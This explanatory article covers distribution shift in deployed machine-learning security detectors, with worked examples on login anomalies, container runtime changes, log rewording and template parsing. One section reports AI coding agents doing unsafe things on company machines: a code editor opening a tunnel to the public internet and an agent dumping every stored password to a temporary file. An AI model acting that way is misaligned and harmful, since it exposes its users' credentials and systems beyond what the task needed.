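# Distribution Shift in Deployed Machine-Learning Security Systems

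## How a security detector learns, and how its surroundings change

A machine-learning security detector learns from past data and then flags new files or activity as suspicious. Organisations use these detectors to find malware, network intrusions and account misuse. Each detector combines a statistical model, a data pipeline that feeds the model, and a threshold above which it raises an alert. Its designers assume that the data it processes after deployment will resemble the data it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between these two sets of data, and drift is distribution shift that arises over time after deployment. Distribution shift can make a detector flag harmless activity or miss attacks even when its code has no faults.

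According to *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser and Garriott, 2021), security teams have used machine learning for nearly twenty years, and they have little choice given the volume of data. In some industries, the number of events that could signal an attack has grown from several hundred to several million a day. But security data go out of date quickly. According to *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024), this happens because the monitored systems change, for instance through operating system updates, and because attackers keep trying to get past the model.

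### One event, from log line to alert

Suppose an administrator logs in to a file server. The server writes a log line recording that it accepted a key, along with the user, address and port. This line becomes part of the detector's telemetry, which is the stream of logs, network records and endpoint events it receives. A parser then separates the line's fixed wording, called its log template, from the values that vary. DeepLog, one of the detectors evaluated in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives each template a number, so the server's log becomes a sequence of numbers.

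The next step computes features, the numbers the model takes as input. For the login, these might include the template number, the template numbers just before it, and the number of times the user logged in during the past hour. Network traffic detectors often group packets with the same source and destination into a "flow" and compute features for the whole flow, because handling every packet separately is difficult at high volume.

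The model turns the features into a score. DeepLog estimates the probability that each template comes next in the sequence, and an improbable template counts as suspicious. Other detectors compress their input, reconstruct it, and use the reconstruction error as the score. If the score crosses the threshold, an analyst receives an alert, investigates, and records a verdict, which may later serve as a training label.

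A change can enter at any of these steps. The activity itself changes if the administrator starts working from home. If a new version of the server software rewords its message, the model receives a template it has not seen before, even though the activity is the same. Features can also become outdated, because many feature extractors rely on a vocabulary that dates from training, such as a list of known software libraries, which leaves out libraries released later.

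*Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this last point with almost 350,000 Android apps in date order. Two copies of a model learned from the first year of data. Whenever a drift monitor raised an alarm, the first copy updated only its classifier and kept the old features, while the second also rebuilt its feature extractor. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65.86% for the first copy and 75.05% for the second. The second copy also retrained from scratch each time, so the new features may not account for the whole gain.

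The detection threshold is just as vulnerable to change. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) warned that a threshold chosen on test data can give quite different results on live traffic, because live traffic is so varied. The correct verdict on an event can also change when an organisation bans a remote-access tool it used to allow, even though the event looks exactly as it did last month.

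### Classifiers and anomaly detectors

The harm from a change depends on the model's training data. A supervised classifier learns from labelled benign and malicious examples and fits a boundary between them. An anomaly detector learns only from normal data and flags whatever departs from it.

Supervised classifiers struggle most with new attacks. A classifier learns a boundary between old malware and old benign software, and a new malware family can fall on either side. Ceschin and colleagues judged that classifiers do reasonably well on known attacks and their close relatives but hardly ever detect entirely new ones. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, found signs of the same weakness in two collections of Android apps, where models' predictions were consistently less confident for malware than for benign apps. They took this as evidence that malware drifts more. That is plausible,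 though predictions would probably be less confident for a rarer and more varied class even without drift.

The main problem for an anomaly detector is benign shift, a change in legitimate activity, which new patches, devices and protocols can all cause. Han and colleagues called these detectors "immune" to drift in attacks because they are trained without attack data, but said that changes in normal activity affect them more severely. They are immune only in the sense that a new kind of attack doesn't invalidate what the model learned. An anomaly detector will still miss an attack, new or old, that resembles ordinary activity.

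Benign shift is also hard to recognise from the alerts. A new backup program and an intruder copying files may both produce high scores, and the model has not been trained on examples of attacks that would help tell them apart. So someone has to check and label the alerts each time normal activity changes.

The contrast is a matter of degree. *SEED* (2026), a paper on updating malware detectors with few labels, notes that supervised malware classifiers also lose accuracy when benign software changes.

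### What exactly shifts

Write x for the features of an event and y for its true status, benign or malicious. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of input is, and P(y|x) is the probability that an input with features x is malicious. A supervised classifier is in effect an estimate of P(y|x). Distribution shift is any change in P(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and labels. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) gives a malware example for each of the usual forms of shift.

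- Covariate shift is a change in P(x). Programs start to call certain operating system functions more often or less often than before.
- Concept shift is a change in P(y|x). A new malware family appears whose features are indistinguishable from those of benign apps, so an input that used to be safe no longer is.
- Label shift is a change in P(y), the overall share of attacks. Malware becomes more prevalent.

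These forms overlap. P(y) is the sum of P(x) × P(y|x) over all inputs, so the share of attacks cannot change while both factors stay fixed. A wave of familiar malware raises P(y), makes malware-like inputs more common, and raises the odds that a borderline input is malicious. Barbero and colleagues noted that it can be extremely difficult to tell how much error comes from each form, and that security researchers therefore tend to call all of them "concept drift". Other authors distinguish the terms. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) uses "data drift" for changes in how often behaviours occur and "concept drift" only for changes in the behaviours themselves, because the second kind of change can degrade a model even when the observed data look the same.

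Researchers disagree about which form malware drift takes. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) holds that it affects only the distribution of the inputs, P(x). Alam and colleagues hold that evolving malware changes the relation between features and labels, P(y|x), and that benign updates mostly change P(x). The disagreement seems to depend largely on what x contains. If x were the complete program and its behaviour, each x would always have the same label, malicious or benign, and new malware would only add new inputs. But real detectors reduce a program to a limited set of features, so two different programs can share the same x. When new malware has the same features as a benign program, P(y|x) changes.

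A change in P(x) can reduce a model's performance even when the correct answers stay the same. A trained model is reliable mainly on inputs like those it saw often in training, so if inputs that were rare in training become common, its errors on them become more common too. Han and colleagues set this kind of change aside on the ground that it does not reduce performance, which would be true of a model that had the right answer for every input.

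Alam and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of change over a year of Android data, using one distance between feature distributions and another between a trained neural network's internal representations. Both distances grew from month to month. The second is only a proxy for a change in P(y|x), because it compares how the network represents the apps without directly using their true labels. The growth was greater in the dataset with the larger, less compact feature set, another sign that the shift depends partly on how designers describe a program.

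Distribution shift can occur without any time passing. Ceschin and colleagues described two malware detectors from different regions of the world, and each missed far more malware when tested on samples from the other's region. A detector bought from a vendor may therefore face distribution shift on its first day of use.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also varies in pace. Sudden drift replaces one pattern with another at once, as when a company switches all its staff to a new remote-access program overnight or attackers release a new kind of attack. In gradual drift, the old pattern becomes rarer while the new one spreads. Recurring drift brings back a pattern that had disappeared, such as year-end accounting work or an old type of attack. Ceschin and colleagues also listed incremental drift, in which attackers make small changes that add up to a visible difference only over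 a long period.

Abrupt drift is the easiest to detect, according to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026). Slow drift is harder to detect because the data changes little from day to day, and comparing this week's data with last week's may reveal nothing. Recurring drift causes a different problem when engineers update the model. Malware families and their feature patterns reappear after an absence, as *SEED* notes, so a model trained only on the latest data may no longer recognise an old threat.

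The pace of change depends on what one measures. The first sample of a new malware family appears on a particular day, but the family's share of all malware may rise over months as criminal groups copy what works, then fall as they switch to something else.

### Why a small rise in false positives matters so much

Because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, a detector is very sensitive to small shifts. Suppose an organisation has 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90 of them, a recall of 90%, and has a false positive rate, the share of benign events it wrongly reports, of 0.001%. That produces about 100 false alerts a day. Analysts therefore receive about 190 alerts a day, and precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is 47%.

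Now a software update makes some harmless activity look unusual, and the false positive rate rises to 0.01%. The detector still catches the same 90 attacks, but it also raises about 1,000 false alerts, so precision drops to 8%. Its accuracy on benign events has fallen only from 99.999% to 99.99%, but analysts who found it useful before now find it nearly unusable.

A drop in the share of events that are attacks can also lower precision. If the false positive rate stays at 0.001% and malicious events fall from 100 a day to 10, of which the detector catches 9, there are still about 100 false alerts a day, and precision is again about 8%. The detector classifies each event exactly as before, so falling precision alone does not show that a model has become worse.

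The argument goes back to Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which appeared in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the tested condition is. Bayes' theorem gives the correct figure:

P(attack | alert) = P(attack) × P(alert | attack) / (P(attack) × P(alert | attack) + P(benign) × P(alert | benign))

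Axelsson imagined a small site with a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records, so a record has a 2 in 100,000 chance of belonging to an attack. With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% if it caught 70% of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even if it caught every intrusion. The false positive rate has the larger effect because it applies to almost all of the data.

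How analysts respond to such alarms is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested that most people would lose all trust in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

Common performance measures, such as the ROC curve, can hide the problem. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate, and on an axis that runs from 0 to 100%, a change from 0.001% to 0.01% is too small to see. Arp and colleagues showed that on artificial data with one positive case for every hundred negative ones, the ROC curve looked excellent while precision was too low for many security uses. Real telemetry is often far more imbalanced.

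### Why the right answers come late

An organisation usually does not know the true status of every event, so it cannot immediately notice a drop in precision or recall. Label delay is the time between an event and a reliable verdict on whether it was malicious. For suspicious files, part of this delay is time spent waiting for analysis. Alam and colleagues pointed out that sandboxes, isolated machines that run a file to observe its behaviour, cannot keep up with daily submissions, and human analysts are even scarcer.

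Many researchers take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs a submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines. Ceschin and colleagues cited a study in which the engines took about 19 days to detect most threats. Verdicts can still change after that. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues followed 14,423 newly submitted Windows files for more than a year and collected verdicts from 65 engines nearly every day. The engines reversed over half of their verdict changes the next day. After fifty days, only 9.37% of the files had a set of verdicts that no engine changed again before the study ended.

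That figure is low partly because a file counts as stable only if none of the 65 engines changes its label. With only the five most stable engines, 88% of files were stable from the first day. Counting a file as malicious once a set number of engines flag it also gives more stable labels. Yet of the 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 104 used labels from a single point in time and ignored later changes. The few that waited did so for between ten days and more than two years.

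Even a short delay in labeling can matter. Ceschin and colleagues tested a continuously updated Android malware detector with and without a drift monitor that relied on true labels. When labels arrived immediately, the monitor greatly improved detection. When they arrived one day late, precision with the monitor halved, and the detector did better overall without it. In their view, what the model is learning is already out of date by the time the monitor reports drift.

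Analysts investigate the alerts an intrusion detector raises, so false alerts get a verdict fairly soon. A missed attack raises no alert and gets no label until somebody discovers it by other means, which makes intrusions harder to label than files in this respect. Musser and Garriott noted that attackers often go undiscovered for months after breaching a network. An organisation may therefore know roughly how precise its detector is this week but have no good estimate of its recall until next year.

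### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Much of this discussion began with *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper by the computer scientists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson. Researchers had published a great deal on using anomaly detection to find intrusions, but very few organisations ran such systems, even though machine learning was succeeding commercially in product recommendation, text recognition and spam filtering. Sommer and Paxson attributed this gap to intrusion detection being a different and harder kind of task.

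In "Outside the Closed World" (2010), Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new things. An anomaly detector attempts the harder task. It learns only from examples of normal activity, and it works only if those examples cover everything normal, which is the "closed world" of the title. Real networks don't meet this condition because traffic varies enormously even without attacks, so an unusual event is often not an attack.

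They added that errors are more serious in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. They also described a "semantic gap" between a detector's report that something is abnormal and the analyst's need to know whether it is harmful and what it means. Good training and test data were scarce, which made sound evaluation difficult. Intrusion detection also has opponents who adapt to the defence, which text-recognition systems seldom face.

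Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow, well-understood target, keep false positives low, and examine why a detector produces its results. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for intrusion detection. A decade later, Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, including mixing past and future data and reporting measures that hide low precision. Every paper had at least three. Introducing that study to a wider readership in 2024, Biggio called Sommer and Paxson's paper influential and wrote that the reality of machine learning in security was still "quite different" from the impressive performance reported in many papers.

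## Changes in users, software and infrastructure

Many of the changes that disrupt a detector come from ordinary work. An employee changes hours, a developer releases a new version, or an engineer moves a service to other machines, usually without knowing that a model has learned the old pattern.

In *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017), Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann described how they looked for intruders in the internal services behind Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. More than 300 services produced tens of petabytes of logs a year, including 450 billion login events. Virtual machines constantly appeared and disappeared as demand changed, and developers kept releasing code that altered the data and undermined the models' assumptions. The services also differed so much that no single anomaly detector suited them all, and building one for each was too much work.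 The three engineers doubted that anyone would ever produce a standard test set for cloud intrusion detection, partly because an artificial environment doesn't change the way a real cloud does.

### Changes in how people work

Suppose an accountant who has always logged in from the office during the day starts working from home in the evening. The login record now contains a home internet provider's address and a late hour, and the connection comes through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link into the company's systems. The data pipeline turns these into features such as the distance from the usual location and the hour of the day. An anomaly detector trained on months of office logins gives the new values a high score, and an analyst receives an alert about legitimate work.

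After engineers retrain the model on the new logins, it treats evening access from unfamiliar addresses as normal, so it is more likely to miss an intruder who uses a stolen password.

Microsoft's first detector for logins from unusual places had a false positive rate of 28% and flagged 280 million logins as "suspicious", probably per day, given 450 billion logins a year. The team then added rules to recognise company proxies, mobile phone networks and likely travel, and the rate fell below 0.001%. The original 28% reflects how varied legitimate logins are at any time, not drift. But the rules list ordinary reasons for a login to come from somewhere new, and such lists go out of date. Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that stale rules can cause a jump in false positives.

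A second Microsoft detector, which flagged logins outside working hours, "quickly backfired". The logs recorded all times in Greenwich Mean Time. The team could not convert them to local time because privacy restrictions had removed the network addresses that would have revealed each user's location. Weekends also fall on different days in the Middle East and the Americas. A company that opens an office abroad can have the same problem with a detector that worked well at home.

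The move to remote work in 2020 shows how far such features can shift within days. On 9 March, Madrid's regional government announced that schools and universities would close two days later. *The Lockdown Effect* (2020) compares traffic before and after the closure on a network that connects 16 of the region's universities and research centres. Incoming connections on a typical day doubled, and outgoing ones fell by almost half. Incoming VPN connections grew 4.8-fold, remote desktop connections 5.9-fold, and connections over SSH, a protocol for running commands on a distant machine, 9.1-fold. Traffic between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. rose by 11% to 24%, perhaps partly because overseas students were connecting from their home countries. By April, a detector trained on February's traffic would have been wrong about which directions, hours and protocols were normal.

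The amount of drift also depends on which features a detector uses. At a large internet exchange in central Europe, the researchers first identified VPN servers by their domain names and found that VPN traffic during working hours rose by more than 200% in March. When they used the standard VPN port numbers instead, they found almost no change.

Attacks can change along with legitimate activity. *Campus Traffic and e-Learning during COVID-19 Pandemic* (Favale, Soro and colleagues, 2020) describes an example at the Politecnico di Torino, an Italian technical university. Incoming traffic fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, and about 500 people a day began using remote desktop to reach their office computers. In the first week of full lockdown, the firewall's reports of scanning and password guessing against remote desktop more than doubled. Attackers had found the many remote desktop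 servers the university had just switched on, so the extra alerts reflected real attacks and could not be dismissed as a harmless side effect of home working. The reports declined after staff changed the firewall's settings, while reports about SSH and internet telephony barely changed throughout.

There is much less evidence on how detectors performed during these months. *Modify Cyber Monitoring to Support a Remote Workforce* (April 2020), guidance from the consultancy Protiviti, warned that tools for spotting unusual user behaviour could no longer rely on their original baselines, but offered no measurements. *Work-From-Home and COVID-19* (Jones, Brucker-Hahn and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 393 staff in security operations centres, the teams that handle alerts. Of these, 42% reported more alerts and 57% reported more phishing emails, so real attacks probably caused some of the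 extra alerts.

*Measuring Changes in Regional Network Traffic Due to COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Measures* (2022) reports that all four types of traffic anomaly it tracked became more frequent, and concludes that attacks had increased. That may be right, since the anomalies included specific kinds of flooding attack. But anomaly counts can also rise when normal traffic changes, and Favale and colleagues found little change in most attack traffic at Turin. The traffic studies establish that detectors' inputs changed greatly within a few days. The alert counts mix false alarms with real attacks, so they don't measure how much false positive rates rose.

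### AI agents on employees' machines

More recently, developers have begun using coding agents, AI programs that carry out programming tasks by running commands on the developer's computer. An agent may open command shells, read stored passwords, download packages and create network tunnels, much as an intruder does early in an attack. It runs under the developer's account, so telemetry records its actions as the developer's, though the developer may not know about them. Before coding agents, such activity without the user's knowledge usually suggested that an attacker had taken over the machine.

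In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a security company whose platform sorts alerts for its customers. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools, and the monthly number of these rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed. A further 5.8% were unsafe practices without an attacker, and 0.02%, around 15 alerts, were real attacks, none of which came from an organisation's own agents.

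Some of the false alarms were labeled as serious threats. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program set off a detection called "Ransomware Operations detected" at several customers. At one customer, a coding agent used a standard Windows program to set up its working environment, and a detection flagged this as an attacker copying tools between machines. That detection produced 55% of the "critical" verdicts in the AI-related data.

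The data come from Intezer, which sells a remedy for the problem they describe. The company was also adding customers during the period, which may account for some of the growth. Fishbein does not separate machine-learning detectors from hand-written rules, and several of the named detections look like rules, so the figures do not measure drift in machine-learning models. They do show that a new tool can make legitimate work resemble an attack, and an anomaly detector trained before the tool arrived can also flag such work by mistake.

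Intezer's platform closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and passed only 5.4%, roughly 3,900, to a human analyst. Agent activity still needs monitoring, because the unsafe practices included an AI code editor opening a tunnel from a company machine to the public internet and an agent writing every password in a Mac's password store to a temporary file. Fishbein recommends running agents in an isolated environment, which limits what they can reach and makes their activity easier to tell apart from the user's.

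### New applications and new versions

A program must make a system call to the operating system to open a file, start another program or send data over a network, and many detectors use the record of these calls as their telemetry. If a new version of a web application stores its sessions in a database instead of files, the server makes fewer calls that open files and more that send network data. This changes the features that count the calls or track their order, so the anomaly score rises and alerts begin on each server as it receives the update, even though visitors to the website may notice no difference. The new version's log messages may also be worded differently.

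*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that keeps learning as user behaviour changes. The paper describes a detector that learned one harmless pattern of Firefox activity and raised an alert when Firefox later read different files and ran a newly downloaded program. A new program's name can also cause a false alert. Microsoft's team built a detector to catch attackers who disguise a tool with a name close to that of a common program. It flagged psping.exe, a popular utility that Azure's own engineers were using, because the name resembles ping.exe.

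In *CAShift*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect detectors that learn from system calls. They built a small cloud with Kubernetes, which runs applications in containers (isolated packages holding a program and the files it needs). On this cloud, they ran three applications: WordPress and Joomla, which manage websites, and Jinja, which fills web page templates with data. They used WordPress versions from 2017, 2020 and 2023, and three versions of Joomla.

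The researchers simulated normal activity with Selenium, a browser automation tool, which followed random links, posted comments and logged in to ordinary accounts. For the attacks, they replayed 20 scenarios, half against the applications and half against the cloud software underneath them. The dataset took more than 90 hours to record. It has 27,000 normal traces (a trace is one recorded stretch of system calls) and either 2,000 or 2,500 attack traces, since the paper gives both numbers.

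### Another container runtime or cloud service

Changes below the application are even harder for its owner to notice. One example is a change of container runtime, the software that starts containers and connects them to the operating system. With runc, a common runtime, a program's system calls go more or less directly to the host's operating system. gVisor adds a protective layer that intercepts these calls and makes its own. Another runtime component, cri-o, produces many calls just by running. If a platform team replaces one runtime with another, a detector on the host receives a very different stream of calls, even if the application and its visitors stay the same.

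Yu and colleagues recorded the system calls made by WordPress and Joomla under three combinations of runtime software and compared how often each call occurred. The largest change in any call's frequency was just over 3% when the application or its version changed, and more than 30% when the runtime changed. The largest difference between normal and attack traces was 4.67%, so by this measure a routine infrastructure change altered normal activity far more than an attack did.

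Where an organization hosts a service also affects its network traffic. When Italian universities moved their teaching online in 2020, the Politecnico di Torino ran the video classes on its own servers, and its outgoing traffic at peak times grew to about 2.8 times its earlier level. The Politecnico di Milano and the University of Turin used cloud services instead, and their outgoing traffic hardly changed. A detector that treats heavy outgoing traffic as a sign of data theft could have raised false alarms at the Politecnico di Torino but not at the other two.

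Moving a service to a cloud provider can also cause missed attacks. If a company replaces its own mail server with a hosted one, the provider now records the mail logins, and the detector doesn't see them unless somebody connects those records to it. The number of alerts falls, and people can easily mistake this for a drop in attacks.

### How much detectors lose

Yu and colleagues trained eight anomaly detectors on WordPress 6.2 running on runc, then tested them in the same environment and in six changed ones. DeepLog, LogAnomaly and LogAD predict upcoming log events. PLELog starts from some logs known to be normal and groups the rest by similarity. SemPCA compresses log features statistically. CHIDS, AE and VAE rely on reconstruction error. CHIDS uses system-call frequencies, while AE and VAE, which the researchers built, use a language model's numerical representation of the log text.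 The table gives each detector's F1 score as a percentage, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Detector | No change | Jinja | Joomla | WordPress 4.8 | WordPress 5.6 | gVisor | cri-o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 95 | 80 | 73 | 72 | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| LogAnomaly | 95 | 77 | 70 | 72 | 93 | 75 | 72 |
| PLELog | 97 | 78 | 71 | 73 | 90 | 74 | 72 |
| SemPCA | 96 | 78 | 71 | 78 | 90 | 75 | 74 |
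| LogAD | 96 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 84 | 62 | 63 |
| CHIDS | 77 | 73 | 66 | 76 | 76 | 67 | 67 |
| AE | 94 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 77 | 61 | 63 |
| VAE | 99 | 93 | 93 | 94 | 84 | 67 | 69 |
| Average | 94 | 81 | 77 | 78 | 85 | 69 | 68 |

Scores fell by 17 percentage points on average, and the largest fall was 34 points, for LogAD under gVisor. Changing the application lowered scores by about 15 points on average, changing the version by 12, and changing the runtime by 25. The column names follow the paper's text, but its later table on combined changes assigns some of the same scores to the other member of a pair, for instance to cri-o instead of gVisor, so the order within each pair is uncertain. This doesn't affect the averages for the three kinds of change.

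Most of the loss came from false alarms. DeepLog's recall stayed between 90% and 95% throughout, while its precision fell from 96% to 52% under cri-o. Benign shift would be expected to cause this pattern, because attacks still look abnormal but more benign activity now does too.

The scores after a runtime change overstate how well the detectors worked, because roughly half of the test traces were attacks. With an even split, a detector that flagged every trace would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 67%. VAE, the best detector before any change, had a recall of almost 100% and a precision of 50% under gVisor, so it was flagging nearly every trace and would be useless on a live network.

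AE still separated attacks from normal activity fairly well under gVisor, despite an F1 score of 61%. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above normal activity regardless of threshold, was 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A new threshold might therefore have recovered some of its performance. DeepLog's area under the curve was only 0.55 under cri-o, so no threshold would have helped much.

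Several features of the experiment limit how far the numbers apply elsewhere. Simulated visitors are more uniform than real ones, which probably raised the scores before the change. The version test moved from a 2023 release to older ones, whereas organisations normally upgrade. The researchers also tried various settings for each detector and reported the best result in each environment. An organisation that has just changed its runtime could not choose settings this way, because it has no labelled attacks from the new environment. The ranking of the changes is more convincing than the exact losses, because the runtime changes produced the lowest average scores by a wide margin.

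Real migrations often combine changes. In the same experiment, VAE scored 67% after a runtime change alone. It scored 65% or 63%, depending on the version, when the WordPress version also changed, and 59% when Joomla replaced WordPress. Operators who make such changes on separate days can more easily tell which one set off the alerts.

### What retraining recovered

Yu and colleagues then retrained AE and VAE on 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the training logs from each new environment. They chose the partial sets at random or with one of three methods designed to pick the most useful examples. The next table compares each detector's F1 score before retraining with the best score among its 13 retrained versions.

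| Change | AE before | AE after | VAE before | VAE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinja | 90 | 86 | 93 | 99 |
| Joomla | 90 | 85 | 93 | 99 |
| WordPress 4.8 | 81 | 90 | 94 | 97 |
| WordPress 5.6 | 77 | 83 | 84 | 97 |
| gVisor | 61 | 89 | 67 | 94 |
| cri-o | 63 | 67 | 69 | 94 |

Retraining restored most of the performance VAE had lost, with a gain of up to 27 points. AE gained as much under gVisor but very little under cri-o, and when the application changed, every retrained version of AE did worse than the original. The paper states that a retrained model was best in all cases, but its figures for AE contradict this.

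Retraining on a small amount of new data could lower a model's score. Retraining VAE on 10% of the Jinja logs, selected by a method called DeepGini, reduced its score from 93% to 57%, while retraining on 50% raised it to 99%. Yu and colleagues suggested that a small amount of new data makes the model confuse what it learned before with the new pattern. They judged ZOL somewhat better than the other selection methods, but random selection produced four of VAE's six best scores, so these results are weak support for a more elaborate method.

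The main obstacle was having people confirm that the new logs contained no attacks, and the researchers did not quantify that effort. Preparing the data took about two hours, and training then took about a minute on one graphics processor.

### A dependency list

Yu and colleagues advised cloud platform operators to work closely with the teams whose applications run on the platform, so that detectors stay up to date. A practical way to do this is for the detection team to keep a dependency list, which records whose work could change the value of each feature its model uses. The hour of a login, for example, depends on the shifts that managers set, on how the logging system records time zones, and on whether privacy rules let the team know where the user is.

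A useful warning gives the start time of the change and the machines, accounts or regions it will affect, so analysts can check whether new alerts match it. Employees often install tools without telling anyone, so some changes will come without warning. A regular inventory of installed software can catch some of these.

A warning about a change explains why alerts might increase, but it doesn't show that any particular alert is false. Most of the attack reports about the new remote desktop servers in Turin were accurate, even though the servers were legitimate. The list below is based on the cases above, and each organisation would need to adapt it.

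| Change | Who makes it | Who should warn the detection team | Likely symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff start working from home or at new hours | Senior managers | Human resources, or whoever runs the VPN | Many accounts score high for location and time within the same few days |
| An office opens in another country | Senior managers | Regional IT staff | Alerts about night or weekend logins, all from one region |
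| Developers adopt a coding agent | Individual developers | Engineering managers, with a software inventory as a backup | Severe alerts about shells, scripts and stored passwords, mostly on developers' machines |
| A team launches a new application | Product team | Release manager | Most of the application's traces look abnormal from the first day |
| An application moves to a new version | Application owner or vendor | Release manager | Alerts start on each server shortly after its update |
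| The container runtime changes | Platform team | Platform team, before the first machine moves | Nearly everything on the affected machines looks abnormal, whatever the application |
| A service moves to a cloud provider | Infrastructure team | Project lead for the move | One source of telemetry shrinks or stops, and alerts about the service disappear |
| New servers become reachable from the internet | IT or network team | Firewall administrator | More scanning and password guessing, much of it real |
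| Privacy rules remove a field from the logs | Legal or privacy team | Privacy officer | Features for location or local time become blank or wrong |
| A rule that filters out expected activity becomes outdated | Detection team | The rule's owner, at a set review date | False alarms return for activity the rule used to recognise |

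## Changes in logging and log parsing

A detector can also fail when people and programs behave as before but the logs of their activity change. This can happen when developers reword a message, an engineer renames a field, or a log collector stops working. Some of these changes cause a flood of alerts, which analysts notice quickly, but others make alerts disappear and can go unnoticed for much longer.

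### A reworded login message

Suppose a server writes this line when someone logs in:

`User alice logged in from 10.0.0.5`

The parser turns it into the template `User * logged in from *`, where the stars stand for values, and gives the template a number, say 17. A new release of the server software then writes this line instead:

`Login ok user=alice src=10.0.0.5`

Alice has done nothing different, and the line contains the same facts. But no existing template matches it, so the parser creates a new one, `Login ok * *`, and numbers it 212.

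DeepLog, the sequence model from the first section, now reports every login as an anomaly. By default, the model accepts an event only if its template is among the nine most likely candidates, given the previous ten events (Du, Li and colleagues, *DeepLog*, 2017). Template 212 was not in the training data, so it can never be a candidate. It also stays in the history for the next ten predictions, which may cause further false alarms. Du and colleagues assumed that a program's set of logging statements is constant, but a new release can change it.

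In *EvLog*, Huo, Lee and colleagues (2023) ran the same tasks on versions 2 and 3 of Spark, a system for processing large datasets, and found that about 24% of the logging statements differed. Most of the differences were added or removed statements that rarely appeared in the logs. Developers had reworded only 1.5% of statements, but these included some of the most common ones and produced almost 9% of all messages.

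The researchers then injected faults, such as stopped processes and lost network connections, and tested whether detectors could find the log messages that revealed them. DeepLog had 86% precision and 95% recall when it was trained and tested on logs from Spark 2. When the same training was followed by testing on Spark 3 logs, recall was still 95%, but precision was 1.7%. Three other detectors did about as badly.

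New wording alone can explain nearly all of this loss. The Spark 3 logs had 1.6 million messages, of which 2,430 were anomalous. A detector that flagged every new or reworded message would raise about 141,000 false alarms and about 2,300 correct ones, a precision of 1.6%. The anomalies came from faults rather than attacks, but attacks would not have changed the number of false alarms.

Huo and colleagues' own detector, EvLog, skips the parser and uses a language model to group messages with similar meanings. Its precision on Spark 3 was 92%, but its recall fell from 97% to 70%. The researchers used a more tolerant threshold for the cross-version test, which may explain part of the drop.

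Du and colleagues suggested a different remedy, in which DeepLog adjusts its model each time a user reports a false alarm. They tested this on logs from Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer on which many message types appeared only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of normal entries, DeepLog had a false positive rate of 40.1% without feedback and 1.7% with it, and found every anomaly in both cases. They assumed that somebody correctly reports every false alarm, which would be a lot of work just after a release.

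Ignoring all new log templates would be easier but unsafe, because some come from error messages that never appear in normal logs. Du and colleagues pointed out that these messages are among the easiest anomalies to detect.

### How Drain builds templates

Drain is a widely used parser that processes each message as it arrives. It splits the message into tokens at the spaces and then follows a tree of fixed depth, branching first on the number of tokens and then on the opening token or tokens. Drain then compares the message, position by position, with each template listed at the end of the branch. The message joins the group whose template has the highest per-token similarity, as *System Log Parsing* (2022) describes, and Drain puts a star in the template wherever the two differ. If the highest similarity is below a threshold, Drain creates a new template instead.

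The old login line has six tokens and the new one has four, so Drain never compares them.

The similarity threshold determines how finely Drain divides messages into templates. `Login ok user=alice src=10.0.0.5` and `Login ok user=bob src=10.0.0.7` share two of their four tokens, a similarity of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, Drain combines them as `Login ok * *`. With a threshold of 0.6, it creates a separate template for each user, so every new employee's first login looks like a new kind of event.

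Wrong merges can hide attacks. Suppose the first two lines in the new format come from Alice mistyping her password and then entering it correctly. `Login failed user=alice src=10.0.0.5` and `Login ok user=alice src=10.0.0.5` share three of four tokens, so Drain merges them at either threshold. A model that receives only the template number can no longer distinguish Alice's failed logins from her successful ones, so repeated guesses at her password from that address would look like repeated logins.

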